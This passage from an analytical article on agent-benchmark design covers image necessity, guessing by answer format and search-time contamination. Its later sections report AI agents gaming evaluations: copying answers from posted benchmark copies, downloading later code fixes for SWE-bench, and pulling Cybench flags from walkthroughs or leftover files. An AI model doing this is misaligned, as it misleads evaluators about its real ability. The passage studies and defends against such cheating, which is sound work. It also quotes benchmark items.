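Step 4 also adds only text. In the headquarters example, the agent has to find the right logo in a crowded picture and identify the company, but it can then finish by reading. This is harder than matching the whole picture, but the agent still uses the image only to identify something. *VisBrowse-Bench* criticizes VDR-Bench by name for this.

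### When every score is low

Gemini's scores on VDR-Bench range from 4.6% to 10.6% across the six conditions. It answered 8.2% of the questions with the image and no search, and 10.6% with both searches. Zeng and colleagues take the low scores without search as clear evidence that models must search to answer the questions. But Gemini scored only slightly higher when it could search, so these scores alone can't show that search is necessary, let alone that the image is.

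These scores show a floor effect. They are so close to the lowest possible value that removing useful evidence can't lower them much, so the comparison can't separate useful evidence from useless evidence. A set of unanswerable questions would produce similarly low scores. Qwen3-VL-30B scored higher on VDR-Bench with captions and text search (7.4%) than with images and both searches (6.0%), but this difference doesn't show that hiding the images helps.

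The remedy is to add a full-evidence condition, which checks that the solver usually succeeds when it has access to all the evidence the question's author intended. In the strictest version, the builder gives the solver the relevant images and pages directly. If an agent scored 80% with them and 8% without the image, the low score would be good evidence that the image matters. If it scored only 12% with all the evidence, the questions might be ambiguous or wrong, or the agent might be unable to use the evidence. VDR-Bench's automatic check in step 5 resembles this condition, but it served as a filter, so there is no score to compare with the others.

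Some of the paper's other results are more informative because the scores are further from zero. Gemini scored 5.4% with the image and text search, 16.2% when it could also search with cropped parts of the image, and 30.0% when its instructions pushed it to crop and search repeatedly. This is reasonable evidence that searching with parts of the image helps with many of the questions. However, the stronger instructions may also have made Gemini work harder in general, and no matching run pushed it to make repeated text searches.

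Some shortcuts probably remain. Zeng and colleagues also measured how often an agent's searches found every person, place and thing on the intended route. On a smaller test set, Gemini answered 18.8% of the questions correctly but found every item on the route for only 13.0%. If both figures come from the same runs, Gemini answered at least 5.8% of the questions correctly without completing the intended search, or nearly a third of its correct answers. It may have recognised things from images, remembered facts or guessed.

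People can provide the full-evidence condition if they have enough time and the same web access. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a set of 300 questions about images, gave people with PhD-level expertise a browser and up to 30 minutes per question. They answered 68.03% correctly, while GPT-5.2 scored 6.0% without tools and 36.0% with text and image search tools. The human result makes it unlikely that broken questions alone explain GPT-5.2's low score without tools.

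Human success on the questions doesn't show that the images were necessary, because people could have used text routes too. *BrowseComp-V³* describes its design as effectively ruling out success through text alone, but reports no run with text search only. Its annotators recorded every search on the intended route, other people repeated those searches, and strong models then filtered out easy questions. A question with a text shortcut that takes ten searches could pass that filter. To show that the image is necessary, a benchmark builder needs the same solver to succeed with full evidence and fail with the image withheld.

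### Removing the web's images

VisSearch-Bench comes closer to this comparison. It is unrelated to the similarly named VisSearch Bench in *SearchEyes* (2026), a set of 1,000 questions about Wikipedia images. Under Wu and colleagues' rule of visual indispensability, neither captions nor text that software can read off an image can replace the critical images. Human reviewers checked tasks for leaks through text and for ways to avoid the intended visual work, and sent faulty tasks back for revision. The paper doesn't report how many faults they found.

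Wu and colleagues then ran three agents under three settings. Under Text, an agent could search the web and read pages. Under Caption, it could also run image searches and reverse image searches, but received written descriptions of the images it found. Under Full, it could inspect those images directly and crop any image. In all three settings, the agents kept the images supplied with the question. The Caption setting therefore differs from the caption test in the VDR-Bench study, where a description replaced the question's own image.

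The table compares each setting with Full on all 204 tasks.

| Agent's model | Setting | Accuracy | Tasks solved under both this setting and Full | Solved only under Full | Solved only under this setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (46 solved under Full, 22.55%) | Caption | 19.12% | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| | Text | 12.25% | 20 | 26 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (32 solved under Full, 15.69%) | Caption | 14.71% | 22 | 10 | 8 |
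| | Text | 8.33% | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B (15 solved under Full, 7.35%) | Caption | 6.37% | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| | Text | 5.88% | 6 | 9 | 6 |

DeepSeek solved 25 tasks under Text, including 20 of the 46 it had solved under Full, so it didn't need images from the web for those 25. It may still have needed the image supplied with the question, since 187 of the 204 tasks come with at least one. The other 17 start from text alone, so solving one of them under Text would show that a solver can do without images entirely. Reporting the results for those 17 separately would test this without new runs.

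The 26 tasks that DeepSeek solved only under Full don't all need images from the web. The Text setting also removed the cropping tool, so the agent could no longer enlarge details of the image it already had. Some differences between settings will be due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once per setting. If Full and Text were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 5 would occur only about twice in 10,000 comparisons. For Caption, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 13 would occur about three times in ten. DeepSeek therefore clearly did better under Full than under Text, but Full's advantage over Caption could be luck.

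Giving the agent text descriptions of web images seems to recover much of the performance it loses without the images. This is consistent with the rule about captions, since a model had to look at each image to describe it. The improvement may also have come from the image searches, which return page titles that can identify what a picture shows. A run in which image searches returned only those titles would distinguish between the two explanations.

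Wu and colleagues designed the benchmark to avoid questions that use an image mainly to identify something before a text search, but the published traces include tasks that look much like these. One task shows a building and asks about its architect, its makerspace and its step-free entrance. GPT-5.5 identified the building as Somerset House in London with one reverse image search and found the rest on text pages. Another task shows an anaesthesia machine and asks about replacement parts. GPT-5.5 read the machine's name from the picture and then worked from text. The question also includes the part number 1407-3333-000, an exposed constant that an agent could search for without the picture.

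Low scores on VisSearch-Bench can also come from the test's own limits. In one task, the agent must check each of 30 architectural drawings and say which show a complete exterior wall. The catalogue titles don't include this information, so the agent has to look at the drawings, but it can view only 20 images per task. An agent that viewed the drawings one by one could not have finished. DeepSeek stopped after classifying two. A full-evidence run would have revealed the problem.

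### Why the choice of agent matters

*VisBrowse-Bench* contains 169 questions about images. Two experts reviewed each question to confirm that answering it required the visual information, and two experts solved it independently. The intended routes to the answers have at least three steps and two pieces of visual evidence. The builders then tested models with no search, with text search, and with text search plus image search and cropping. The models could see the question's image in all three settings.

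Gemini 3 Pro gained mostly from text search, while Kimi-K2.5 gained mostly from the image tools. Gemini scored 23.7% without search, 38.5% with text search and 40.2% with all the tools. Kimi scored 21.3%, 21.9% and 41.4%. The image tools added only about three correct answers for Gemini but 33 for Kimi. A builder who tested only one model might decide that images from the web hardly matter (with Gemini) or that text search is nearly useless (with Kimi).

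Gemini's result is more relevant to finding shortcuts, because one agent reaching the answer is enough to show that a route exists. Claude 4.6 Opus did better still, answering 72 of the 169 questions with text search and no images from the web. Of the eleven models the builders tested in all three conditions, seven gained more from text search than from the image tools added after it. The builders nonetheless conclude that text retrieval alone can't easily supply the visual evidence. That may be true of many questions, but the expert reviewers evidently approved a large number that agents can answer without searching for images.

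One published trace shows how this can happen. The question starts from a poster for the film *Iron Man*, leads to *Oppenheimer*, and requires naming the actor who played the character dressed in black in a conversation by a lake in Princeton. Before searching, Claude 4.6 Opus recalled that the scene was between Oppenheimer and Einstein and that Tom Conti, the correct answer, played Einstein. It then looked for images of the scene to check the clothes, but these could at most help it choose between two actors it had already identified.

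Another question in the same benchmark asks for the colour of a singer's tie on a tour poster. The agent found the poster but asked the page reader for a text summary instead of inspecting the image. The summary included a blue jacket but no tie, so it could not replace the image. The agent answered "blue", but the tie was black.

### Text inside the picture

An agent can also turn the picture into a text search. For *MMSearch-Plus*, Tao, Teng and colleagues (2025) took many of their 311 questions from video frames of sports matches, concerts and games. They chose images that a direct Google image search couldn't find, and asked about something outside the frame, such as when a singer's performance took place. Annotators tested their questions on at least two commercial models, blurred revealing parts of images, and dropped questions that models could still answer without search.

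OpenAI's o3 scored 15.1% with no search, 19.3% with whole-image search results, 37.0% with text search and 36.0% when it could choose between text and image search. The small gain from whole-image search suggests that the selection of images worked. But o3 did as well with text search alone as it did with both kinds available. The pattern was the same on the 239 questions that no tested model could answer without search, where o3 scored 31.4% with text search and 27.3% with both, so memory doesn't explain it.

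Much of the explanation is that the pictures contain writing. Models read a sign, logo or caption in the image and typed the words into a text search. Tao and colleagues examined ten traces each from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions with such writing, and found that o3 relied on text search alone in eight and Gemini mostly did so in seven. The agents were still using the given image. The questions average 12.5 words, and one is "What is the name of the previous level?", which offers almost nothing to search for without the screenshot. The questions therefore seem to need the given image, but often they can be answered without an image search. This is a flaw only if the score is supposed to measure image search.

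Although the totals are similar, adding image search raised o3's score on film and television questions from 30.0% to 42.5% and lowered it on sports questions from 35.2% to 24.1%. People who spent 10 to 20 minutes per question with a browser scored 22.8%, lower than o3, so the human baseline doesn't show how many questions are answerable and can't serve as a full-evidence condition.

Adding a tool also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. The model o3 answered 23 questions correctly when the researchers supplied whole-image search results but missed them when it could choose its own searches. Tao and colleagues read the traces from ten of these misses and found that o3 had never run an image search in nine of them, apparently because its reasoning treated the picture as already understood. The difference in performance between text search and the full set of tools therefore depends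 partly on the agent's choices. To measure what the images contribute, a builder can supply image search results automatically in one run and withhold them in the other, with text search available in both.

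## How the form of the answer affects guessing

A model with neither the photograph nor any tools may still answer the Tarnwick question correctly. If the question was "In which city did its architect study?", the builder has some reason to suspect a shortcut. If it was "Did its architect study in Vienna?", the model had an even chance of guessing right, so the result means very little. Both versions require the same evidence, but the yes/no version will fail a simple leak check about half the time even if it has no shortcut.

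### Chance over several tries

If each guess has a chance *g* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries is right is 1 − (1 − *g*)ᵏ, and the chance that all of them are right is *gᵏ*. The table gives both for three tries. The values of *g* for the number and the name are invented but plausible.

| Form of answer | Example | *g* | At least one of three right | All three right |
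|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Did the architect study in Vienna? | 1/2 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| One of four options | Did she study in Berlin, Paris, Rome or Vienna? | 1/4 | 57.8% | 1.6% |
| Small number | How many busts are above the door? | 1/4 | 57.8% | 1.6% |
| Name | Which town is the library in? | 1/100 | 3.0% | 0.0001% |
| Complete list | Which of these 12 other libraries did she design? | 1/4,096 | 0.07% | Almost 0 |

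A builder who discards every question that a model gets right at least once in three tries will lose seven in eight sound yes/no questions, but only 3% of sound questions that ask for a name. Discarding only the questions that the model gets right all three times keeps most of the sound yes/no questions, but it also misses real shortcuts, because a model that answers correctly through a shortcut 70% of the time will get all three tries right only 34% of the time. DatBench's thresholds differ by format for this reason.

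The formulas assume that the tries are independent, but they often aren't. A model biased towards "no" may answer "no" all three times, so it will be right every time or never, and repeating the question doesn't help. The builder can instead write a second version of the question with the opposite answer, such as "Did the architect study somewhere other than Vienna?", and suspect a shortcut only if the model gets both versions right.

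Small counts are easier to guess than they seem. The number of busts above a door, for example, is probably between two and six. Measurements are much harder to guess. One BearCubs question is about the straight-line distance a tagged snow leopard travelled between two sightings four hours apart, which could be almost anything up to several kilometres. If the scorer accepts approximate answers, measurements become easier to guess.

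### Lucky answers in a blind test

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can infer from images and videos beyond what these directly show, such as whether a car would fit between two others. People answered 93.1% of the 522 tasks correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6%. Without the images and videos, the same model scored 6.6%. In three tries at each task without them, it passed 67 at least once but only four every time.

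Guo and colleagues conclude that the model was guessing on two-way questions at about the rate chance predicts. Their figures allow a rough check. A score of 6.6% over 1,566 tries is about 103 correct answers. The four tasks it always passed account for 12 of them, which leaves about 91 for the 63 tasks it passed on some tries but not all. So it must have passed about 35 of those tasks once and 28 twice.

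| Times passed in three tries | Observed tasks | Expected from 77 tasks with *g* = 0.5 | Expected from 85 tasks with *g* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | About 35 | 29 | 37 |
| Twice | About 28 | 29 | 24 |
| Three times | 4 | 10 | 5 |

Both sets of expected figures assume that the model had no chance on the remaining tasks, and both give about 67 tasks passed at least once. Coin flips would have produced about ten tasks that the model always passed, so the observed results are less consistent than coin flips. A guessing chance of 0.4 fits better, partly because it was chosen to fit.

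A chance of success slightly below one half would make sense if the model sometimes declined to answer. Guo and colleagues say they removed the media and changed nothing else, but in the system prompt they print for the blind test, they tell the model not to guess if it lacks information. A model that answers four times in five, and guesses between two options at random when it does, has a 0.4 chance of being right. The figures therefore fit guessing fairly well, but confirming it would require knowing how many of the 67 tasks were two-way questions. The 6.6% is probably an underestimate, as in other blind tests that let models decline.

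The benchmark has no multiple-choice questions, because its builders wanted to prevent models from eliminating options. But some of its questions still offer options in their wording. One asks whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat, and another asks which side of a player a puck passed on. The blind model got the puck question right on its first try, while the model with the video got it wrong on all three tries.

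Some correct guesses included an explanation. One question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The blind model answered no and added that the director was too far away, although it had no information about the distance. A reader who saw only this answer might take the explanation as evidence that the model had access to the scene.

The scoring doesn't penalise such inventions unless they contradict a point the answer is required to make. The judge, another language model, compares the answer with a reference answer and a list of these required points, without seeing the image or video. In 71.5% of the tasks there is only one required point, so a correct "no" is enough.

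Asking for evidence doesn't always prevent guessing either. Another question asks what process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and what visible evidence supports the conclusion. The blind model passed by answering that it was a flash flood and describing exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs. The mud and rescue workers mentioned in the question already suggested a flood, and the model could guess the damage from that.

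This was a leak in the wording rather than a lucky guess, yet the model failed the question on at least one of its other tries. A builder who checked only the four tasks the model always passed would have missed it. The question would be safer if it also required an unpredictable detail, such as which bank of the channel the largest tree is lying on. Each additional detail required multiplies the odds against a guesser, provided that one detail doesn't give away the next.

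### Answering without the question

Models can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from its options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models only the options from multiple-choice questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. Larger models tended to do better.

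In slides about the work, Balepur gives the example of a question that asks for all the zeros of a polynomial in a finite field. The options are "1", "2", "2, 3" and "6". A student who understands none of this could choose the correct answer, "2, 3", because it is the only option with two numbers. *Artifacts or Abduction* advises writing the correct and incorrect options in the same style and reporting the score from the options alone as a baseline.

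Newer models still benefit from seeing answer options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with the options visible before the model reasons and with no options. Reasoning models were especially good at using the options.

Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, ran the test with images. Their benchmark, PoVisLE, has 2,366 questions about Polish language and culture, in three formats. They tested models with the full input, without the image, and without the question but with the image and any answer options. The table gives the results for the best model, Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning on.

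| Format | Everything | Without the image | Without the question | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.89% | 54.20% | 51.54% | 50.00% |
| Multiple choice | 65.94% | 29.08% | 55.99% | 0.38% |
| Open answer | 64.51% | 12.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Without the image, the model scored highest on the yes/no questions, but a larger share of the open questions leaked. It got 387 of the 714 yes/no questions right, only 30 more than coin flips would give. It also got 73 of the 603 open questions right, where random answers would give none. If it guessed at random on the yes/no questions it couldn't answer, then it could answer about 8% of them without guessing, compared with up to 12% of the open questions.

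The random score for multiple choice is so low because Kołos and colleagues ask each question several times, moving the options round by one place each time, and give credit only if the model is right every time. With four options, a model that picks at random has a (1/4)⁴ chance of getting credit, or about 0.4%. The method works well against a model that favours the first option.

It does little against a model that favours a particular answer. A model that rates "Vienna" as likely and picks it wherever it appears still has a one-in-four chance of passing. Three of the six models scored 24% to 29% without the image, which is far above 0.38% but not much above what such consistent guessing would give. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 4.35%, so it probably changed its choice between rounds or declined to answer.

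Steady guessing can't explain how the models scored when they weren't shown the question. The six models scored 39.50% to 55.99% on multiple choice, or 70% to 88% of what each scored when given everything. Kołos and colleagues suggest that the image often fits only one option, or that some wrong options are implausible. If the Tarnwick question offered Vienna, Lima, Osaka and Nairobi, a model could choose Vienna because the building looks European, without finding the architect or even knowing that the question was about one.

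Such a model has skipped the reasoning that the question was written to require, but a blind test wouldn't reveal this because the model has used the image. Kołos and colleagues tried to prevent this while building the benchmark by reviewing questions that models answered correctly more than about 60% of the time from the image and options. They substituted more plausible wrong options, added options (sometimes including "none of the above"), or made the question open-ended. The remaining high scores suggest that plausible wrong options are hard to write, so an open-ended question is safer when it has a single clear answer.

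### One answer and no hedging

BearCubs uses only open questions. Each must have a short, unique answer, mainly to make checking easy, and lists and sets aren't allowed. Song and colleagues wrote an automatic grader that agreed with their own marking 98.7% of the time on whether an answer was correct. It accepts a number written in another format, but it doesn't accept 303 kg for 302 kg.

Song and colleagues also argue that guessing is difficult because the answer could be anywhere on the web. Their results only partly support this. OpenAI's Deep Research guessed the answers to five of the 55 non-text questions, which makes them about as easy to guess as multiple-choice questions with eleven options. They are much harder to guess than yes/no questions, but some of the answers are colours or small numbers, which have few likely options.

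An agent can improve its odds by giving more than one answer. If ten cities are equally likely, naming one gives a 10% chance of including the right one, and naming five gives 50%. Song and colleagues therefore give no credit for hedged answers, even "I'm leaning towards" followed by the correct answer. Otherwise, an agent could mention several possibilities and leave the grader to find the right one. The rule does seem harsh on an agent that is honest about its doubts.

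VisSearch-Bench has a narrower rule. An answer scores zero if it names incompatible candidates without ruling out the wrong ones, even when the correct one is among them. If the correct answer is Vienna, an agent may also discuss Prague as long as it ends by rejecting it.

Lists need a further rule, because an agent could otherwise include every possible item. Wu and colleagues count a task as solved only if the answer contains "all and only the required content". In the task about the 30 architectural drawings, an agent scores zero if it lists all 30 or leaves out one that belongs.

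With this rule, lists are the hardest answers to guess. One task shows 12 museum objects and asks which of four photography setups each one needs, based on its official size and material. An agent that chose setups at random would get all 12 right about once in 17 million attempts. GLM-5.3-Flash solved the task by cropping out each object, identifying it and opening its museum record.

Partial credit makes guessing worthwhile again, because random assignment would put three of the 12 objects in the right group on average. Wu and colleagues report a separate Process Score, which gives credit for individual results and parts of the answer. On the 68 tasks about sets of objects, GPT-5.5 without any tools fully solved only one, but its Process Score was 21.23%. It could have earned much of that legitimately, from the images it was given and what it knew. Still, a builder looking for shortcuts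 should rely on the all-or-nothing score and use partial credit to see where agents went wrong.

### Whether realistic tasks can qualify

People often ask questions that don't have one short answer, such as requests for a comparison, a list of suitable products or an explanation. Sometimes the right reply is that nobody knows. Song and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of BearCubs. For such questions, they suggest that agents give a credible source for each possible answer and that evaluators grade the sources.

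VisSearch-Bench shows that a strict benchmark can include at least some of these tasks. Its question about Somerset House asks about the architect, makerspace and step-free entrance, as well as which wing is shown, when it was completed and what offices it once housed. A visitor might well want to know several of these things, and someone guessing would have to get all of them right.

Requiring a complete answer makes more work for the builder and makes the scores less informative. The builder has to establish the full answer, so Wu and colleagues chose sources with a fixed set of entries before writing the questions. A single mistake loses all the credit, so the strict score alone can't distinguish an agent that missed one drawing from one that found none. With search, GPT-5.5 had a Process Score of 44.10% on the tasks about sets but solved only 8.82% of them.

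Questions with no answer are also hard to test blind. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, one task asks what caused a pile of debris, and the reference answer is that the cause can't be determined from the image. A blind model that follows the instruction not to guess would say that it can't tell, and the judge might well mark this as correct. The builder could require the answer to explain what is missing from the picture, or leave such questions out of the blind test.

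Strict matching can also reject good answers. PoVisLE accepts "powstanie warszawskie", the Warsaw Uprising, but not a capitalized version, because standard Polish spelling requires lower case. That may be fair in a test of Polish, but Kołos and colleagues describe a harder case. Poles usually call a certain type of socialist-era housing *wielka płyta*, while an architect might give an equally correct but more technical description. They handle such cases by specifying the form of the answer more closely or by making the question closed. These changes make the answer easier to mark but can also make it easier to guess.

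### Hints in the wording

A question that specifies the form of its answer narrows the candidates. In the BearCubs question about Patatap, asking for a "basic color" prevents a dispute over whether the circle is turquoise or teal, but it leaves a guesser with perhaps ten colours. The pink background also rules out pink, since a pink circle wouldn't show up.

PoVisLE's prompts state how long the answer should be and, where relevant, its grammatical form. In one example from the grading instructions, the question is which dynasty the king on a banknote belonged to, and the answer must be one word in the nominative case. Poland had only a few royal dynasties, so a model could name the Jagiellonians without seeing the banknote. The subject of this question narrows the possible answers much more than the grammar does.

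Builders should therefore distinguish hints about how to write an answer from hints about what it is. Asking for only a surname, or for a distance in kilometres, rules out hardly any candidates. But if the Tarnwick question asked which capital on the Danube the architect studied in, only Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade would remain.

A benchmark builder can estimate how much a hint helps a model guess by asking the model for its ten most likely answers without giving it the image or tools. The builder does this once with the hint and once without it. If the correct answer is usually among the ten, the question is little harder to guess than a multiple-choice question with ten options, so one correct answer without the image or tools is weak evidence of a shortcut.

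## Copies of the question and answer on the web

The Tarnwick question could pass every check on the day its author finishes it and still have a shortcut a month later, because copies of the question and answer can appear on the web after the checks. If the builders publish the benchmark and its answer key on a dataset-sharing site, another user might upload a second copy, a research paper might print the question as an example, and somebody might post it on a forum with the answer. An agent that searches for the burnt-down ropeworks may then find a page with the whole question and "Vienna" underneath.

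In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured search-time contamination, in which an agent retrieves clues derived from the test itself.

### Blocking one site

Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents on GPQA, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 difficult questions written by experts). They logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if a source's address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Hugging Face is a site where researchers share datasets and models.

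The agents retrieved a source containing the question and its answer for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA runs, so the paper's overall figure of about 3% fits HLE best. In one trace, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in an uploaded copy of HLE and submitted the answer from the copy.

Checking addresses is quick but crude. The software looked for the letters "hle", so it would count a Hugging Face page of sports data with "athlete" in its address as a leak, but miss a copy of the question on a personal blog.

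On HLE, Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Han and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative fall, but their chart plots differences in accuracy, so they probably mean percentage points.

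The effect on a whole benchmark also depends on how many questions leak. If *s* is the share of questions affected, the inflation is

*s* × (accuracy on them with the leak − accuracy on them without it).

For HLE, that gives 3.4% of 15 points, or about half a point, and even less if the fall is a relative 15%. Half a point matters only when two agents are nearly tied.

The rerun also showed that blocking the site lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on contaminated GPQA questions. The first comparison had hidden this effect, because the agents did no better on those questions than on the others.

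Sites other than Hugging Face may also host copies. In another run, the researchers limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release, since such pages can't be copies of it. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those with no search. The gap between restricted and unrestricted search may come partly from contamination on other sites and partly from useful newer information. The date filter can also fail when a page doesn't record its publication date.

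### Three levels and their detectors

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* looks beyond Hugging Face. It tests six sets of medical questions that are widely copied on exam-preparation sites, question banks and forums. It mainly uses Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent whose full traces the researchers could read. It distinguishes three levels of leak and introduces a detector for each.

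The mildest level is benchmark metadata leakage, in which a search returns URLs that point to a benchmark or to a site that hosts test questions. The agent may not have opened any of them. The detector compares each URL with a list of patterns, including Hugging Face datasets, GitHub, flashcard sites and the names of the benchmarks. The list also includes "test", "quiz" and "question", so the detector could flag a hospital's page on blood tests.

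At the next level, question-context leakage, a page contains the question's wording or its source passage but not the answer. The detector finds the longest unbroken run of characters that the page and the question share (the longest common substring) and divides its length by the length of the question. An exact copy scores 1. If a forum user copies the 105-character Tarnwick question but writes "burned-down" instead of "burnt-down", the longest shared run is 55 characters and the score drops to 0.52. The detector can also miss a source passage that the question's author paraphrased.

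The most serious level is explicit answer leakage, in which a page contains both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether a page has this leakage. Its instructions require a long word-for-word match with the question and the correct answer beside it. They exclude a similar question about a patient of a different age and medical guidance from which a reader could work out the answer.

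The researchers checked the judge by hand-labelling the traces for 160 questions from one set, Medbullets. In this sample, every leak the judge reported was real (100% precision), and it found five in six of the real leaks (83.3% recall). But the judge reported only ten leaks on all 298 Medbullets questions, so the recall figure rests on at most 12 real leaks. On MedQA, people checked only the leaks the judge had reported, and about 95% were real.

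### Whether leaked questions are equally hard

The table shows how often Tongyi DeepResearch opened a web page with the question and answer, and how accurate it was on questions with and without a metadata leak. The questions with a metadata leak include those for which it found the answer online. HLE-149 is a carefully checked set of biology and chemistry questions from HLE.

| Benchmark | Questions | Posted answer found | Accuracy without a metadata leak | Accuracy with a metadata leak |
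|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 90.24% | 86.12% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 94.24% | 95.68% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 74.38% | 80.00% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 92.78% | 88.03% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 20.78% | 29.17% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 37.64% | 44.97% |

The agent found the question and answer posted together online for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. The paper concludes that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This matches the gap on HLE-149 between the agent's overall accuracy (24.83%) and its accuracy on questions without a metadata leak (20.78%). The gap measures inflation only if the questions with and without leaks are equally hard, which the researchers state as an assumption.

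Their own figures give good reason to doubt it. The agent found posted answers to only three of the 149 questions and got all three right, but three questions are worth only 2 points. Unless the judge missed several leaks, posted answers can't explain a 4-point rise. The agent also scored 27.27% on the 66 questions with only a metadata leak, where the detectors had found neither the question nor the answer on any page it opened. The whole difference could also be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between groups of this size about one time in four.

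On MedMCQA, the benchmark with the most posted answers, the same subtraction gives a negative result. The agent scored 87.34% overall, 2.9 points below its score on questions without a metadata leak. This is more likely because agents search longer on hard questions, and so have more chances to come across a flagged address, than because contamination hurt the agent. Posted answers could instead make contamination look more helpful than it is if the questions that many sites copy tend to be familiar ones.

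Comparing the agent's answers to the same question over time avoids this problem. The researchers checked its tentative answer when it found a posted answer and again one turn later. Accuracy rose from 7.69% to 89.74% on MedQA and from 19.25% to 79.45% on MedMCQA. However, they counted a turn with no tentative answer as wrong, and the same agent scored 89.00% on MedQA with search switched off, so it would probably have answered many of these questions correctly anyway. A posted answer didn't always help at once, because some sites list the options in a different order and the agent at first chose the wrong one.

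They also used a Cox model, a method from medical statistics for studying how soon an event happens. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer. The model writes the chance of that event at turn *t*, if it hasn't yet happened, as

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁(*t*) + *β*₂*x*₂(*t*) + *β*₃*x*₃(*t*)),

where *h*₀ is the chance with no leak and each *x* changes from 0 to 1 when that kind of leak occurs. Finding a posted answer multiplied the chance by between 2.2 and 8.9, depending on the benchmark. The 8.9 comes from HLE-149, which had only five such turns. The model separates the three kinds of leak from one another, but it has no term for a question's difficulty, so it doesn't remove the original problem.

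Frequent exposure to leaked answers doesn't necessarily inflate a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but its score rose only from 97% without search to 99% with it, and it had little room to rise further. Earlier tests by Han and colleagues found that Gemini almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, so a check limited to that site could easily miss such leaks.

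Valyu, an agent that draws on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78% according to the main text and 65 of 100 according to the appendix. Finding the source article would spoil a test of medical reasoning, but an agent doing research ought to find the paper that answers the question.

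### Answers outside the search tool

On November 28, 2025, CAISI published its account of solution contamination, which covers copies of a benchmark and other information that an agent wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates.

In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix old bugs in open-source software. The developers have already fixed these bugs, and the newer code is online. OpenAI's o3 downloaded a later version of a program and read the fix, which a programmer working on a new bug couldn't do. This has the same effect on the score as search-time contamination, but it doesn't meet Han and colleagues' definition because the newer code has nothing to do with the benchmark.

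In another benchmark, Cybench, an agent must break into a system or examine software to obtain a secret string called a flag. The tasks come from past competitions, and competitors have published walkthroughs of them. GPT-5 downloaded one, searched it for the letters that begin the flag, and submitted the string it found. CAISI also found that some agents had read a flag in a configuration file accidentally left in the test environment, which required no internet access.

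CAISI found these cases by having several language models read each trace along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified were solved through contamination. These are lower bounds because the reviewers could have missed cases.

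GPT-5 and o3 reached the outside material through command-line and coding tools. A filter on search results would not have stopped them, so an evaluator has to control every internet connection.

### BrowseComp's answers and old queries

BrowseComp's answers have also appeared in public. In 2026, Anthropic revised its scores after finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some answers by unintended routes. A system of several agents had solved 11 questions this way. Anthropic added the leaking pages to its blocklist of sites and pages that agents may not open, then reran the 11 questions. The system still solved eight, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system solved five, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

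Unlike in Han and colleagues' reruns, the agents had already answered all of these flagged questions correctly. Agents vary from run to run, so they might have missed some of the questions the second time even without the blocklist. For single agents, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers wrong instead of rerunning the questions. This takes less compute but is probably too strict, because the multi-agent systems could solve many of their flagged questions without the leak.

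Anthropic also described a leak that agents create themselves. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page for each search, with the query in the page's address. If an agent searches such a site for "Ida Corrow library architect Vienna", a search engine may later show the resulting page to another agent. The page shows which names the earlier agent had connected and perhaps what it had guessed, though it contains no evidence about Corrow. Because the guess could be wrong, the page might either help or mislead the later agent. Every new test run can add more of these pages.

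### Blocking known copies

The simplest remedy is to stop agents from reaching known copies. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, measured how much this changed BrowseComp scores. They first searched the traces for queries and URLs that mentioned the benchmark or its usual hosts. A language model then checked whether the returned text closely matched the question. Their filter checks both the agent's queries and the results, and blocks dataset pages, code repositories and URLs containing a benchmark's name. They also restricted access to local files.

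| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, unblocked | Accuracy on those runs, blocked | Overall score, unblocked | Overall score, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
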